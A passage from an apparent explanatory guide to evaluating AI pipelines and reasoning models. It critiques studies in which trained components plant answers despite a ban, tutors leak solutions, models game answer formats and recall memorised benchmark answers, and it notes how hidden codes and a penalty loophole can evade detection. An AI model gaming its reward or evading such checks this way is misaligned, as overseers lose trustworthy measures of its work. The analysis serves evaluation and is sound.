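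Yoon and Kim concede several limitations. They tested repairs in only one domain, with one arrangement of components and one action. Their measure of adaptation comes from the diagnosis itself, so it can't independently confirm the explanation. Two AI judges agreed poorly on the severity of the router's errors, scoring 0.128 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Yoon and Kim attribute the low score to most ratings being near the maximum. The second judge still rated the router worse than the query rewriter in 42 of 50 tasks.

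Adaptation is more plausible when components train together, as the decomposer and solver did in the invented pipeline at the start of this section. A solver that receives planted answers throughout training gets little practice at finding answers itself. To test for this, the evaluator can give the edited messages to both the untrained and the trained solver. Suppose the untrained solver scores 36 on them and the trained solver 30. Removing the planted answers then lowers the untrained solver's score by 12 points and the trained solver's by 30, and training has made the solver worse at finding answers itself.

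### Sending different versions to different readers

When two components read the same message, the evaluator can send a different version to each. A chatbot's error can spread through the chatbot's memory or through the user's next question, and Xiao and colleagues used this method to separate the two routes.

For each conversation, they prepared a correct reply and a wrong one that differed in a single claim, keeping the remaining wording as similar as possible so that little besides the error would vary. The memory updater and the simulated user each received one of the two replies, which gave four combinations. This applies the four-score method to routes.

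The conversations ran for 15 turns, with the error in turn 3. With Qwen2.5-7B, sending the wrong reply by both routes raised the share of next replies containing the error by 58.4 percentage points, but twelve turns later the increase was only 4 points. The error lasted longer in memory, and the model could still repeat it when asked directly about the fact. The memory route contributed more to these lasting effects than the question route. The interaction between the routes was mostly negative or near zero, perhaps because a second route adds little once the error has arrived by the first.

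The comparison favours the memory route, however. Xiao and colleagues kept only conversations in which the wrong reply put the error into memory (125 of 144 for Qwen2.5-7B), but they didn't require that reply to change the user's next question. The routes also mix after the first turn, since a false memory can lead to a false reply and then to a misguided question. The memory effect therefore covers everything that follows from an error entering through memory, including later effects on the user.

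The ranking of the routes doesn't seem to depend on the judge. When a second AI model rejudged all 35,280 outcomes, the measured error rates were lower, but every total effect had the same direction.

### When a damaged message scores higher

Deleting useful information from a message should not raise the score. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses this principle to audit models for having seen benchmark questions in training. A "router" passes the question to a "worker" that never sees the original. In the clean condition, one router forwards the question as fully as possible. In the noisy conditions, one to nine routers each delete part of it, rewrite it and add irrelevant text.

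Song and colleagues tested 12 models on 100 multiple-choice questions. Five models scored above their clean baseline with one noisy router, and ten did with eight noisy routers. They argue that the fragments combine into cues that trigger a model's memory of the benchmark.

The principle is sensible, but this experiment doesn't establish memorisation. Nine damaged copies can together contain more of the question than one imperfect copy, and the clean condition never used more than one router. Song and colleagues describe only the clean router as banned from giving the final answer. If the noisy routers had no such ban, they may have solved the question and passed on the answer, which would be a breach of their role rather than memorisation of the benchmark.

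The scores also suggest technical faults. Qwen3.5-122B answered 39 of 100 questions correctly in the clean condition, none with three to seven noisy routers, and 54 with eight. A model is unlikely to get all 100 multiple-choice questions wrong by misunderstanding them, so a formatting failure seems more likely. The largest gain, 26 points, came from a model with a clean score of only 16.

Chance could also explain some of the gains, because an improvement of even one question counted. If the noise had no effect, roughly half of the models would still score above their baseline. Each model's single clean score was also the baseline for all nine comparisons, so one unluckily low score could make the model look suspicious in all of them.

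A better audit would use equal numbers of clean and noisy routers, apply the same ban to both, repeat the clean run and add the original question as a condition. The same test is useful for a pipeline. If damaging the decomposer's sub-questions raises the score, the evaluator should check whether the damage introduced an answer before drawing conclusions about the solver.

### Messages unlike anything the receiver has seen

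If a solver fails on an edited message only because the message looks strange, the evaluator overstates the shortcut's share.

An empty message is the extreme case. Chen and colleagues prove that when later components read a message word for word, blanking it changes their input by an amount that depends on how rarely the sender would write nothing. More reruns don't reduce the resulting bias. They solve this by drawing replacements from the sender, so that every replacement is a message it might have written.

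For planted answers, the evaluator can sample 20 lists of sub-questions per question from the trained decomposer and compare the lists that leak the answer with those that don't. Comparing lists for the same question keeps differences in difficulty between questions from distorting the result. But for some questions every list may leak the answer, and lists that don't leak it may split the question differently from those that do.

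These natural lists therefore work best as a check on editing. If edited lists score 30% and natural lists without leaks score 42% on the same questions, the editing has probably damaged the lists. The evaluator should then improve the editing before reporting a share.

### Redaction that removes too much

Deleting a planted name such as "Nepal" makes the question unanswerable, so the redactor has to replace the name with "#1". This still fails if the decomposer wrote "Nepal" without including a sub-question about which country Mount Everest is in, because "#1" then refers to nothing. The evaluator can insert the missing sub-question, but that is part of the decomposer's job, so it is better to report the score both with and without the added step. The score without it shows the effect of only editing names, and the score with it shows what the solver could do with a complete list.

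A sham edit controls for damage by changing a message as much as redaction does without removing a planted answer. For example, the evaluator can replace a place name that appears in the original question with an equally clear description. If real redaction lowers the score by 30 points and the sham edit lowers it by 5, about 25 points depend on the planted answers. This subtraction assumes that the effects of damaging the message and removing the answer are additive, so a large sham effect is a reason to edit more carefully.

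Another useful test is to run the redactor on messages that contain no planted answers. It should leave them almost unchanged, and any fall in the score shows that it is removing legitimate content.

### Answers the redactor misses

The opposite error occurs when an answer survives redaction. The score stays high, and the evaluator credits the shortcut's contribution to better splitting.

Paraphrasing disrupts codes that depend on exact wording, such as an answer hidden in the first letters of the sub-questions. A separate model should rewrite the messages without seeing the passages, and a program should check that the rewrite adds no names. Paraphrasing has no sham version to use as a control, but the evaluator can also paraphrase the untrained decomposer's messages for comparison. If the score falls only for the trained decomposer, the exact wording of its messages contributed to the score.

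Giving the messages to a different solver provides further evidence. If redacted messages help the trained solver but not an equally capable solver that never trained with this decomposer, the decomposer and trained solver may share a code, or just a harmless phrasing convention. The evaluator should therefore paraphrase the messages and check whether the advantage disappears.

Neither test catches a clue like "the country whose flag isn't a rectangle", which identifies Nepal in any wording and to almost any reader. To detect such clues, the evaluator can give a separate model the original question, but not the passages, and have it guess the answer to each step, first without the redacted message and then with it. If the message makes the guesses much more accurate, the redaction probably left some of the answer in. The test works best on obscure facts, because a model will guess a well-known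 one, such as the location of Mount Everest, correctly both times.

The improvement can be expressed in bits. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, value a message by how much it raises the probability of the correct option, given what each receiver already knows:

value = Σ<sub>receivers</sub> log<sub>2</sub>(probability after ÷ probability before)

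A message that raises one receiver's probability from 1/4 to 1/2 is worth one bit, and a message that repeats what the receiver already knows is worth zero. These probabilities could be calculated exactly because the agents shared entries from a small table of ratings, but the paper acknowledges that open-ended tasks would need another method. An evaluator would have to estimate the probabilities from the guessing model's answers.

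Good splitting can also raise the guessing model's success a little by making the question clearer. The untrained decomposer's messages, or ideal messages that pass the leak rule, show how much improvement to expect from a clearer question alone. Evaluators can also find out where an answer came from by altering the passages, as Cao and colleagues did. They can transplant a model's written reasoning in much the same way as a message.

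## Splitting the gains of a model that reasons before it answers

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. An evaluator can treat such a model as a small pipeline, in which a reasoning step writes the chain of thought and an answering step reads it. The same model performs both steps, and the answering step still sees the original question. Training can therefore raise the score by making the written reasoning more useful or by making the model better at answering straight from the question.

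A reward for correct answers doesn't favour either route. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen2.5-3B on 40 reasoning tasks. To measure how much the reasoning text affected the answer, they cut the text off at each point, forced the model to answer, and checked how much the probability of its final answer had changed. During training, the text's influence decreased on 19 of the 40 tasks.

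They then trained the model again to answer without reasoning. On tasks where the reasoning text had ended up with little influence on the answer and little information for an outside reader, the model without reasoning scored about 5 percentage points higher than the one with it. On the other tasks it scored 18 points lower. So the same model, trained with the same method, can need its reasoning text on some tasks and not on others.

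### An experiment on rating images

*Of Chains and Gains* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) looks for both routes in models that rate image quality. It uses the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads images and text. The score is the rank correlation between the model's ratings and the average ratings of human viewers, where 1 means both rank the images in the same order and 0 means no relation.

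The model received one reward for giving a rating close to the human average and another for ordering images correctly. Neither was based on its reasoning. The training images came either from KADID-10k, a set of artificially distorted images, or from KonIQ-10k, a set of images with naturally occurring flaws.

Li and colleagues considered three hypotheses: the gain runs through the chain, it runs directly from image to rating, or it uses both routes. To test them, they kept the image and the prompt fixed and changed only the chain:

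- **Swap:** insert the chain that the same model wrote for a different image.
- **Filler:** replace the chain with meaningless text of the same length.
- **Shuffle:** put the chain's own words in random order.
- **Transplant:** give the trained model the base model's chain for the same image, and the other way round.

These are the results of the first two on KADID-10k, for the base models and the versions trained there with the closeness reward:

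| Model | Own chain | Filler | Swapped chain: match with the image shown | Swapped chain: match with the other image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base 7B | 0.601 | 0.651 | 0.053 | 0.598 |
| Trained 7B | 0.893 | 0.893 | 0.809 | 0.355 |
| Base 32B | 0.576 | 0.593 | −0.038 | 0.584 |
| Trained 32B | 0.819 | 0.806 | 0.393 | 0.667 |

When the reasoning chain was swapped for one about a different image, the base models rated the image described in the text and almost ignored the actual input image. After training, the 7B model relied more on the image than on the text, but the 32B model still relied more on the text.

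Replacing the text with filler hardly lowered any model's score, and the base models even improved slightly. Shuffling changed the scores by at most 0.019. A base model evidently follows text that describes an image and otherwise relies on the picture. The swap therefore measures how far wrong text can mislead a model, while filler tests whether the model needs the text.

An earlier paper, *Reasoning as Representation* (2025), inferred instead that training had shifted an image-rating model's dependence from the image to its reasoning text. It found that when the trained model produced its score, 95% of its attention weight on earlier content fell on that text. Li and colleagues reply that the model can attend to its reasoning without the content of that reasoning determining the score. The filler results support them, since heavy attention to a text doesn't show that the rating would change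 without it.

### The same reasoning, 94% or 5% of the gain

The transplant supplies the two mixed scores needed to divide the gain. For the 7B model with the closeness reward on KADID-10k, the four scores are:

| | Base model's chains | Trained model's chains |
|---|---|---|
| Base model rates | 0.601 | 0.876 |
| Trained model rates | 0.879 | 0.893 |

The four cells are comparable because they use the same test set, prompt and measure, every chain goes with the image it was written for, and the scores with a model's own chains come from the same experiment as the transplants.

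Training raised the score by 0.292. Giving the trained model's reasoning chains to the base model raises its score by 0.275, or 94% of the gain, which is the pure indirect effect of the reasoning text. Giving the base model's chains to the trained model lowers its score by only 0.014, or 5% of the gain, which is the text's total indirect effect. The interaction is −0.261, nearly as large in magnitude as the gain, because either better text or a better rater alone produces almost all of the improvement.

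The combined result favours the third hypothesis, as Li and colleagues conclude: training improved both the text and the model's direct reading of the image, and the trained model barely depends on the better text. Someone who ran only the first transplant would have concluded that the model had learned to reason about images, and someone who ran only the second that its reasoning had little effect on its answers.

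A correlation can't exceed 1, so whichever improvement comes second has less room to raise it. This limit doesn't explain much of the contrast, because the shares change only to 89% and 9% under Fisher's z-transformation, a standard way to stretch differences between high correlations. The 5% figure is less precise than it looks, because 0.014 is a small difference and the table of results has no margins of error.

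The 94% may also include gains that don't come from better reasoning. The transplant moves the whole chain, including any rating the model has already named in it, so the base model may partly be copying an answer. Filler alone raised the base model to 0.651, so about 0.05 of the 0.275 might come from removing the base model's own unhelpful text.

The other 7B models show a similar gap. With the ordering reward on KADID-10k, the shares are 79% and 7%. The model trained and tested on KonIQ-10k with the closeness reward has shares of 89% and 26%.

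### A larger model, and the choice of what to put back

The 32B model gives a different picture on KADID-10k:

| | Base model's chains | Trained model's chains |
|---|---|---|
| Base model rates | 0.576 | 0.792 |
| Trained model rates | 0.659 | 0.819 |

The gain is 0.243. Adding the trained chains to the base model produces 89% of it, removing them from the trained model eliminates 66%, and the interaction is only −0.056. Li and colleagues conclude that at this size the chain accounts for most of the gain and still affects the score. On KonIQ-10k, which this model hadn't trained on, removing the chains eliminates 65% of the gain, so the result holds on more than one test set. But it comes from a single trained 32B model, which is weak evidence for a general effect of size.

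The filler result complicates their interpretation. Replacing the trained 32B model's chain with the base model's chain lowers its score by 0.160, or 66% of the gain, but replacing it with filler lowers the score by only 0.013, or about 5%. Most of the 66% therefore seems to come from the model following bad reasoning rather than from losing its own chain.

Another comparison gives filler to both versions. Training then improves the 32B model from 0.593 to 0.806, preserving 88% of the original gain, and the 7B model keeps 83% of its gain. These are controlled direct effects. Filler of the same length may still let a model compute something without writing it down, so the test rules out a need for the words but not for the extra steps.

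Both ways of removing the text are legitimate. Restoring the old chain shows where the gain came from, while substituting filler gives a result closer to what a company would want to know before switching the reasoning off.

Some of the gain also comes simply from steadier ratings. Li and colleagues sampled each model 512 times per image and found that averaging the base model's ratings recovered part of the gain from training. The averaged base model often matched or beat a single rating from a trained model on types of images left out of that training, but the trained models stayed well ahead on the types included in it.

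### A planted cue

None of these shares measures how much of the gain is legitimate. A model may rate images well by looking directly at them, and it may also write fluent reasoning based on a worthless clue. Li and colleagues therefore trained new 7B models on KADID-10k with clues planted in the prompt. In about 90% of the training examples, one version of the clue appeared with highly rated images and the other with poorly rated ones. Control models saw the same clues in random order.

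| Clue in the prompt | Clue matches quality | Clue removed | Clue reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The letter A or B | 0.843 | 0.821 | 0.799 |
| A good or bad source | 0.881 | 0.781 | −0.027 |
| A suggested rating of 4.50 or 1.50 | 0.878 | 0.760 | −0.011 |
| A neutral sentence, eight times or once | 0.891 | 0.827 | 0.594 |

The controls scored between 0.814 and 0.825 in every condition. They come from a separate training run, so their scores aren't comparable with the 0.893 above. Every model trained on informative clues beat its control when given a matching clue and scored below it when given a reversed one. This happened even when the clue was only the length of an irrelevant passage.

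The source clue also shows that the attribution and retraining questions have different answers in real data. Removing the clue from the trained model lowers its score by 0.100. The control, for which the clue was useless in training, scored only 0.058 less than the model with a matching clue, because the control had learned to judge the images better. An evaluator who took the first figure as the loss from training without the clue would overestimate that loss by more than two-thirds.

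The clue could affect the rating through the reasoning text or directly, and either path would be a shortcut. An evaluator could test which path the clue takes by swapping reasoning chains written under opposite clues.

### Mathematics: borrowing a few words

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) also tried to break down the gains from reinforcement learning in mathematics. They used 120 problems from AIME, an American school competition, to test Qwen3-4B-Base and a version they had trained on correct answers.

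They generated the solution with the base model and ran the trained model on the same text. Where the two models' top choices for the next token (a word or part of one) differed, which was at about 4% of positions, they used the trained model's choice.

| Who chooses the words | Attempts solved |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00% |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.23% |
| The same opening, with the base model's own top choice at disagreements | 14.74% |
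| Trained model's choice at disagreements | 18.44% |
| Trained model | 19.32% |

The borrowed tokens recovered 90.5% of the gain, and the opening word alone recovered 35%. The trained model usually begins "Alright, I have this problem", and "Alright" seems to lead the base model to a more careful kind of solution. Later borrowed tokens added another 5.2 points. A rule that imitated the trained model by inserting "Wait", a word that model often uses, cut accuracy to 4.48%.

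The 90.5% is less surprising because both models had the same first choice at the other 96% of positions, so the mixed text is close to what the trained model would have written anyway. The result doesn't show that the gain is simple, since picking the right word at the right position took a trained model that had read all the text so far.

All these figures are gains from *adding* something to the base model, so they resemble pure effects. Zhang and colleagues warn that the recovery rates may overlap and shouldn't be summed as independent contributions. The 5.2 points, for example, are the gain from the later choices when "Alright" is already there.

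They count every extra correct answer as a gain, without separating real gains from spurious ones. They are cautious about whether training taught the model anything new. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%, so training mostly made success more reliable. A related study, *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), nudged the internal activity of base models at 5% to 12% of tokens. This recovered about 76% of the gain from reinforcement learning, but only 11% of the gain from training on another model's solutions.

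### Mathematics: separating formatting from reasoning

When a grader accepts answers only in a certain format, better formatting can look like better mathematics. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) scored each solution in two ways. Strict accuracy, like the training reward, required the right answer in the specified format, while lenient accuracy required only the right answer.

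To see what changed inside the model, they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into features that people can often interpret. They fitted a single set of features to all saved versions of the model, so each feature kept its meaning throughout training. The features that grew most responded to arithmetic signs, paragraph breaks and the marks around formulas.

| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Strict | Lenient | Wrapper used |
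|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| After short training | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |
| Before training, with the growing features added | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |

Strict accuracy more than tripled while lenient accuracy hardly moved. Adding the features to the untrained model did at least as well as training it. (The paper's abstract puts the recovery at around 80%, but these figures imply all of it, with wide margins of error.)

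Du and colleagues count only the gain in lenient accuracy as better reasoning, and that gain grew with longer training. After another 2,000 steps, lenient accuracy was 40.8%, against 30.0% for the base model in that comparison, while use of the wrapper rose from 10.8% to 98.3%.

The four-score method can divide that longer run. Strict accuracy is roughly lenient accuracy times the rate of wrapper use, which assumes that the model wraps right and wrong answers equally often:

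| | Old wrapper use | New wrapper use |
|---|---|---|
| Old reasoning | 3.2% | 29.5% |
| New reasoning | 4.4% | 40.1% |

Better reasoning accounts for 3% of the gain if it is counted first and 29% if it is counted second. The interaction is positive this time because a correct answer scores nothing unless the model wraps it.

Whether a gain from better formatting is legitimate depends on the component's role. Such a gain isn't evidence of mathematical ability, but it is legitimate when the component has to return answers in a form the next component can read.

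Du and colleagues also found a small set of features that the trained model needed for arithmetic. Removing them cut its lenient accuracy on school problems from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a set of formatting features made almost no difference. But forcing the arithmetic features on in the base model gained only about 6 points, while training gained about 34 in the same comparison. They suggest that the trained model has to sustain this activity as it works, so forcing the features on by a constant amount can't replace it.

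Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a one-billion-parameter model through 13 saved versions as its first-try accuracy on school problems rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. Planted arithmetic errors left equally clear traces in the model's internal activity throughout, and the only clear change was at the final answer. This fits the idea that training mainly changed what the model outputs, but the study covers only one small model with a small gain, and a detectable trace doesn't necessarily affect the answer.

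### Mathematics: answers from memory

Some models improve in mathematics even when they are trained with rewards that are random or favour wrong answers. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Spurious Rewards Paradox* that such training leads Qwen2.5-Math-7B to recall test answers it had memorised from its original training data. They copied internal activity between versions of the model from before and after the reward training, and traced the recall mainly to layers 18 to 20.

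They then put the old weights back in part of those layers. On a set of supposedly memorised questions from the MATH-500 benchmark, accuracy fell from 98% to 86%. The base model scored 78% on the same set, so the reset removed 12 of the 20 points gained. On LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark they treat as free of leaked answers, the reset made no difference.

A detector built for practical audits weakens the suspect units only on questions that look memorised. It acted on 79 of 128 MATH-500 questions that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards, and accuracy on all 128 fell from 100% to 85.2%.

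Yan and colleagues count a gain as genuine if it doesn't depend on this recall, but their way of choosing questions makes that hard to judge. They treat a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, but a question that training taught the model to solve would show the same pattern. A base model that scores 78% on questions it supposedly gets wrong must often have missed them by chance the first time, or faced a different test. And because the 128 questions were selected so that the score starts at 100%, almost any disturbance would lower it.

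The unchanged scores on the new benchmarks, AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench, are weaker evidence than they appear, because the detector never acted on either one. The unchanged LiveMathBench score after the weight reset is more convincing, because that intervention was applied. Even so, about 85% of the suspicious successes remained after the audit, and the experiment doesn't show whether they came from reasoning or from memory stored elsewhere.

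### From one model to several

The image-rating model could always use the picture, whatever the text said, but a solver that receives only sub-questions has nothing to answer if the evaluator blanks them. So the 7B model's weak reliance on its text is a poor guide to pipelines like the one with the decomposer. In those pipelines, better messages and a better solver are less likely to substitute for each other, so the shares from adding and removing may be closer.

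Models can rate image quality fairly well from text alone, though less well than with the picture. In *Understanding Pure Textual Reasoning for Blind Image Quality Assessment*, Li and Nishida (2026) had models rate images from their own written descriptions, without the picture. For an existing trained model, the correlation with human ratings, averaged over six datasets, fell from 0.789 with the picture to 0.713 without it. Training a model to rate each image both from the picture and from its text narrowed the gap, with correlations of 0.789 with the picture and 0.762 without it. Deleting words like "good" and "poor" had little effect, so the descriptions contained more than an overall judgment of quality.

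The closest evidence on separate models comes from *Reasoning that Travels* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave four weaker models the original problem and increasingly long portions of the reasoning from three stronger models. When given the complete reasoning, the weaker models came close to the stronger ones' accuracy.

On AIME problems, when receivers had to answer immediately, 94.5% of their first successes came at or after the point where the answer appeared in the text. When they could continue the reasoning themselves, 88% of first successes came before that point. The receivers must have been able to solve some of these problems alone, so 88% overstates how often the partial reasoning helped. But *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) also found that a weak model improved quickly when it received part of a stronger model's reasoning.

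Copying mattered less on other tasks. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, 64% of first successes came before the answer appeared, even when receivers had to answer immediately. This is probably because receivers often already knew the answer or guessed it.

Whether a model may legitimately state the answer in its reasoning also depends on the setting. A single model breaks no rule by doing so, because it was going to answer anyway. If a designer splits the work between two models and tells the first not to solve the problem, the same sentence is a planted answer. Transplanting whole chains of reasoning can't separate the planted answer from useful reasoning, so redaction is still necessary.

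This matters for training methods that try to make reasoning more useful to others. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) proposes cutting off a model's reasoning at a random point between 30% and 90% of the way through, and rewarding the model if a second model can finish it correctly. With this reward, more of the gain comes from the reasoning text. But a model could also earn the reward by stating the answer in the first third of its reasoning.

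In many pipelines the receiver sees both the message and the original material, as the image-rating models did. In the swap experiment, both base models were given the picture but still gave the rating that belonged to another image, because the text described that other image. A solver with access to the source passages may likewise follow a wrong message, and an evaluator can test this by deliberately sending it a wrong message.

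## Retraining with the shortcut penalised

Editing messages shows how a trained pipeline performs without its planted answers. An evaluator can also retrain the pipeline with the shortcut penalised and measure how much of the gain remains. Cao and colleagues got their figure of 86% this way.

### Two pipelines, each trained twice

In the decomposer pipeline, Cao and colleagues paired the decomposer with a much weaker solver, partly because this gives the decomposer more to gain by leaking. The pipeline uses multi-step questions from the MuSiQue collection, with 200 in the test set.

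Their other pipeline answers yes-or-no questions from the HotpotQA collection, such as whether Mount Tamalpais and Mount Diablo are in the same state. One component turns the question into a search query, a simple search program fetches passages from Wikipedia, and a reader answers the question. The query writer and the reader are both 3-billion-parameter models, and the search program doesn't change during training. The reader is supposed to answer from the passages, or to say that they don't support an answer. The test set has 176 questions.

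Both pipelines trained for ten epochs (passes through the training questions) with a reward for correct final answers, and then again from the same starting point with a penalty for departing from the role. Cao and colleagues ran each version with three random seeds, which fix the chance choices made during training. These are the averages at the end:

| Pipeline | Measurement | No penalty | Penalty |
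|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposer | Accuracy | 0.550 | 0.297 |
| Decomposer | Share of sub-questions with a planted answer | 0.596 | 0.143 |
| Decomposer | Accuracy without passages | 0.050 | 0.080 |
| Retrieval | Accuracy | 0.447 | 0.380 |
| Retrieval | Accuracy when passages imply the opposite answer | 0.589 | 0.869 |
| Retrieval | Accuracy with an unrelated passage | 0.187 | 0.030 |

The decomposer planted answers in 14% of its sub-questions before training. Without the penalty, that rate tripled in a single epoch after the fourth and ended at 60%. With the penalty, it stayed at about 14%. Removing the passages cut accuracy to almost nothing in both versions, so neither answers many questions from memory. But this test can't show which component found the answer in the passages.

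For the retrieval pipeline, the main test swaps in a passage that reverses the correct answer, such as one that places Mount Diablo in Nevada. The reader model got 86% of these questions right before reinforcement learning. After training without the penalty, it scored not far above 51%, which Cao and colleagues give as chance. They conclude that it had come to rely on its memory.

Guessing would explain the results about as well as memory would. A reader with a perfect memory would get almost every reversed question wrong, so a score near one half doesn't point to memory in particular. The test with unrelated passages is also ambiguous, because a reader that guessed on 37% of the questions and declined the rest would score about 0.187, and the original model scored 0.205 before any training. The ordinary accuracies, 0.447 and 0.380, are both below the 0.5 expected from random guessing on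 yes-or-no questions, presumably because the reader declines when the search fetches the wrong passage. Guessing on another 13% of questions would be enough to produce the difference between them. That would still break the reader's role, but it would be a different shortcut from using memory.

Some results also differ from one part of the paper to another:

| Measurement | Main table | Elsewhere |
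|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, no penalty: accuracy with reversed passages | 0.589 | 0.54 in the text, 0.75 in the comparison of penalty strengths |
| Retrieval, no penalty: accuracy | 0.447 | 0.34 in the comparison of penalty strengths |
| Decomposer, strongest penalty: accuracy | 0.297 | 0.35 in the comparison of penalty strengths |

The comparison of penalty strengths may have used different seeds or stopped at a different epoch. Either way, the two accuracy figures for the unpenalised retrieval pipeline differ by 10.7 points, more than the 6.7-point drop attributed to the penalty.

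### How the penalty works

Role Anchor measures how much the role prompt changes the model's predictions and penalises the model if that effect changes during training, without checking for leaks.

Each component has a role prompt and a neutral prompt. The decomposer's neutral prompt lacks the worked example and the ban on naming answers, and the reader's neutral prompt contains only an instruction to answer concisely.

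**Compare the two prompts.** For each possible next token *v* after the text *h* written so far, take the log-ratio of the two predictions:

u(h, v) = log p(v | h, role prompt) − log p(v | h, neutral prompt)

A positive value means that the role prompt makes the token more likely. Suppose the decomposer has written "What is the population of" and can continue with either "#1" or "Nepal":

| Next token | Role prompt | Neutral prompt | u | u after centring |
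|---|---|---|---|---|
| #1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| Nepal | 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.92 | −0.69 |

**Centring the values** means subtracting the average of u over the candidate tokens, which is −0.22 here. In the experiments, the candidates were the five tokens with the highest probability under the current model.

A frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning supplies the reference values. The penalty L is the squared difference between the current and reference centred values, averaged over candidates and positions in the text. If training made the decomposer write "Nepal" 80% of the time under both prompts, both values of u would be zero and the penalty would be 0.69², or 0.48.

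Training maximises the expected reward minus a penalty λL, where the weight λ sets how much the role counts relative to accuracy. In their main results, Cao and colleagues used a λ of 1.00 for the decomposer pipeline and 0.05 for the retrieval pipeline.

Centring matters because of how the two predictions relate. The role prompt acts as if it multiplied each neutral probability by a factor ρ(v), which is large for tokens it favours, and then divided by a number Z so that the probabilities add up to one:

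p(v | role) = p(v | neutral) × ρ(v) ÷ Z, so u(v) = log ρ(v) − log Z

Suppose training improves the model's predictions in general and leaves ρ alone. Z changes, so every u moves by the same amount, even though the role prompt favours the same tokens as strongly as before. If g is the change in each u and ḡ is the average change, then

average of g² = average of (g − ḡ)² + ḡ²

An uncentred penalty would include ḡ² and so discourage ordinary learning. Centring leaves only the first term.

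This also creates a loophole. Suppose training raises the probability of "Nepal" from 50% to 80% under the neutral prompt and from 20% to 50% under the role prompt. Both values of u rise by 0.45, the centred values don't change, and the penalty is zero. Yet under the role prompt the decomposer now plants the answer two and a half times as often. The penalty preserves the difference the role prompt makes, but doesn't enforce the rule in that prompt. The leak rate stayed at 14% in the experiment, so this doesn't seem to have happened there, but an evaluator can only know that by counting leaks separately.

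The penalty can also apply to legitimate learning. If the decomposer learns to write clearer sub-questions only when it sees the role prompt, its behaviour differs more between the prompts and the penalty grows.

### The check before training

Preserving the role prompt's effect is useful only if the prompt works in the first place. Cao and colleagues therefore ran the original models with both prompts before training:

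| Measurement | Role prompt | Neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Reader: accuracy with reversed passages | 0.659 | 0.580 |
| Reader: accuracy with an unrelated passage | 0.205 | 0.272 |
| Decomposer: share of sub-questions with a planted answer | 0.130 | 0.210 |

The role prompt did better each time, by 7 to 8 percentage points, which they count as a pass. These margins are small, since with 176 questions the standard error of the difference between two separate samples would be about 5 points, although using the same questions for both prompts makes the comparison more precise. For the reader, the check also examined a different model from the one the penalty refers to, because the retrieval pipeline had a short stage of supervised training before reinforcement learning.

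The decomposer's role prompt removed only about two-fifths of the leaks. The penalised decomposer therefore still planted answers about as often as the untrained one, so its gain doesn't show how much a pipeline without leaks would gain.

### Where the 86% comes from

The decomposer pipeline scored 0.240 before training. Ordinary training added 0.310 and penalised training added 0.057, so the gain shrank by 82% (1 − 0.057 ÷ 0.310). Cao and colleagues report 86% ± 19% because they averaged over the seeds.

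Three invented pairs of runs show how both figures can be right:

| Run | Gain without penalty | Gain with penalty | Share that disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 points | 0 points | 100% |
| B | 31 points | 2 points | 94% |
| C | 42 points | 15 points | 64% |
| Average | 31 points | 5.7 points | 86% |

The three shares average 86%, with a standard deviation of 19, while the share calculated from the average gains is 82%. Averaging the shares weights every run equally, however small its gain, so 82% better summarises the points lost. If the real ± 19 is also a standard deviation, a conventional 95% confidence interval from three seeds would run from about 39% to well over 100%.

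The choice of test questions also adds uncertainty. The penalised gain of 5.7 points is about 11 questions out of 200. Treating the scores before and after training as separate samples gives it a margin of error of nearly 9 points. Both scores come from the same questions, so the true margin is probably smaller, perhaps 6 points. In that case, the penalised gain could be between zero and about 12 points, and the share that disappeared could be between 62% and 100%. Running more seeds on the same 200 questions wouldn't remove this uncertainty.

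The study gives good evidence that penalised training achieved much less than ordinary training, but it doesn't establish the share to within ten percentage points.

### A different penalty gives a different share

Cao and colleagues trained the decomposer pipeline with the penalty λ set to 0.05, 0.10, 0.50 and 1.00. The leak rate fell almost steadily as the penalty grew, but accuracy was lower at 0.10 and 0.50 than at 1.00, where it partly recovered to 0.35. If that score replaced the 0.297 in the main table, the share that disappeared would be 65%.

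They suggest that a strong penalty forces the decomposer to find a legitimate way of splitting questions, whereas weaker penalties don't fully push it to adopt one. If so, the score after penalised training depends both on how much the decomposer still leaks and on what it finds to do instead.

A light penalty (λ = 0.02) raised the retrieval pipeline's accuracy to 0.41, from 0.34 with no penalty in the same comparison. Accuracy with reversed passages rose from 0.75 to 0.90. Cao and colleagues think mild pressure towards the passages helped because they were a better source than the model's memory. Because accuracy rose under the penalty, the share of the gain that disappears would be negative. This would mean only that the penalty led training to a better reader, not that the shortcut lowered the unpenalised reader's score.

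The AI tutors of Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues show how far the share can move. Their penalty subtracts λ from the reward whenever an AI judge finds that the tutor gave away the solution or was unhelpful. In a "hard" version, a rejected dialogue earns −λ whatever the student achieves. The last column is calculated from their results, with the untrained tutor's rise of 11.3 points as the baseline:

| Penalty in training | Rise in solve rate (points) | Dialogues with a leak | Share of training gain that disappears |
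|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2 | 89.5% | |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% | 21% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% | 44% |
| λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% | 46% |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% | 29% |
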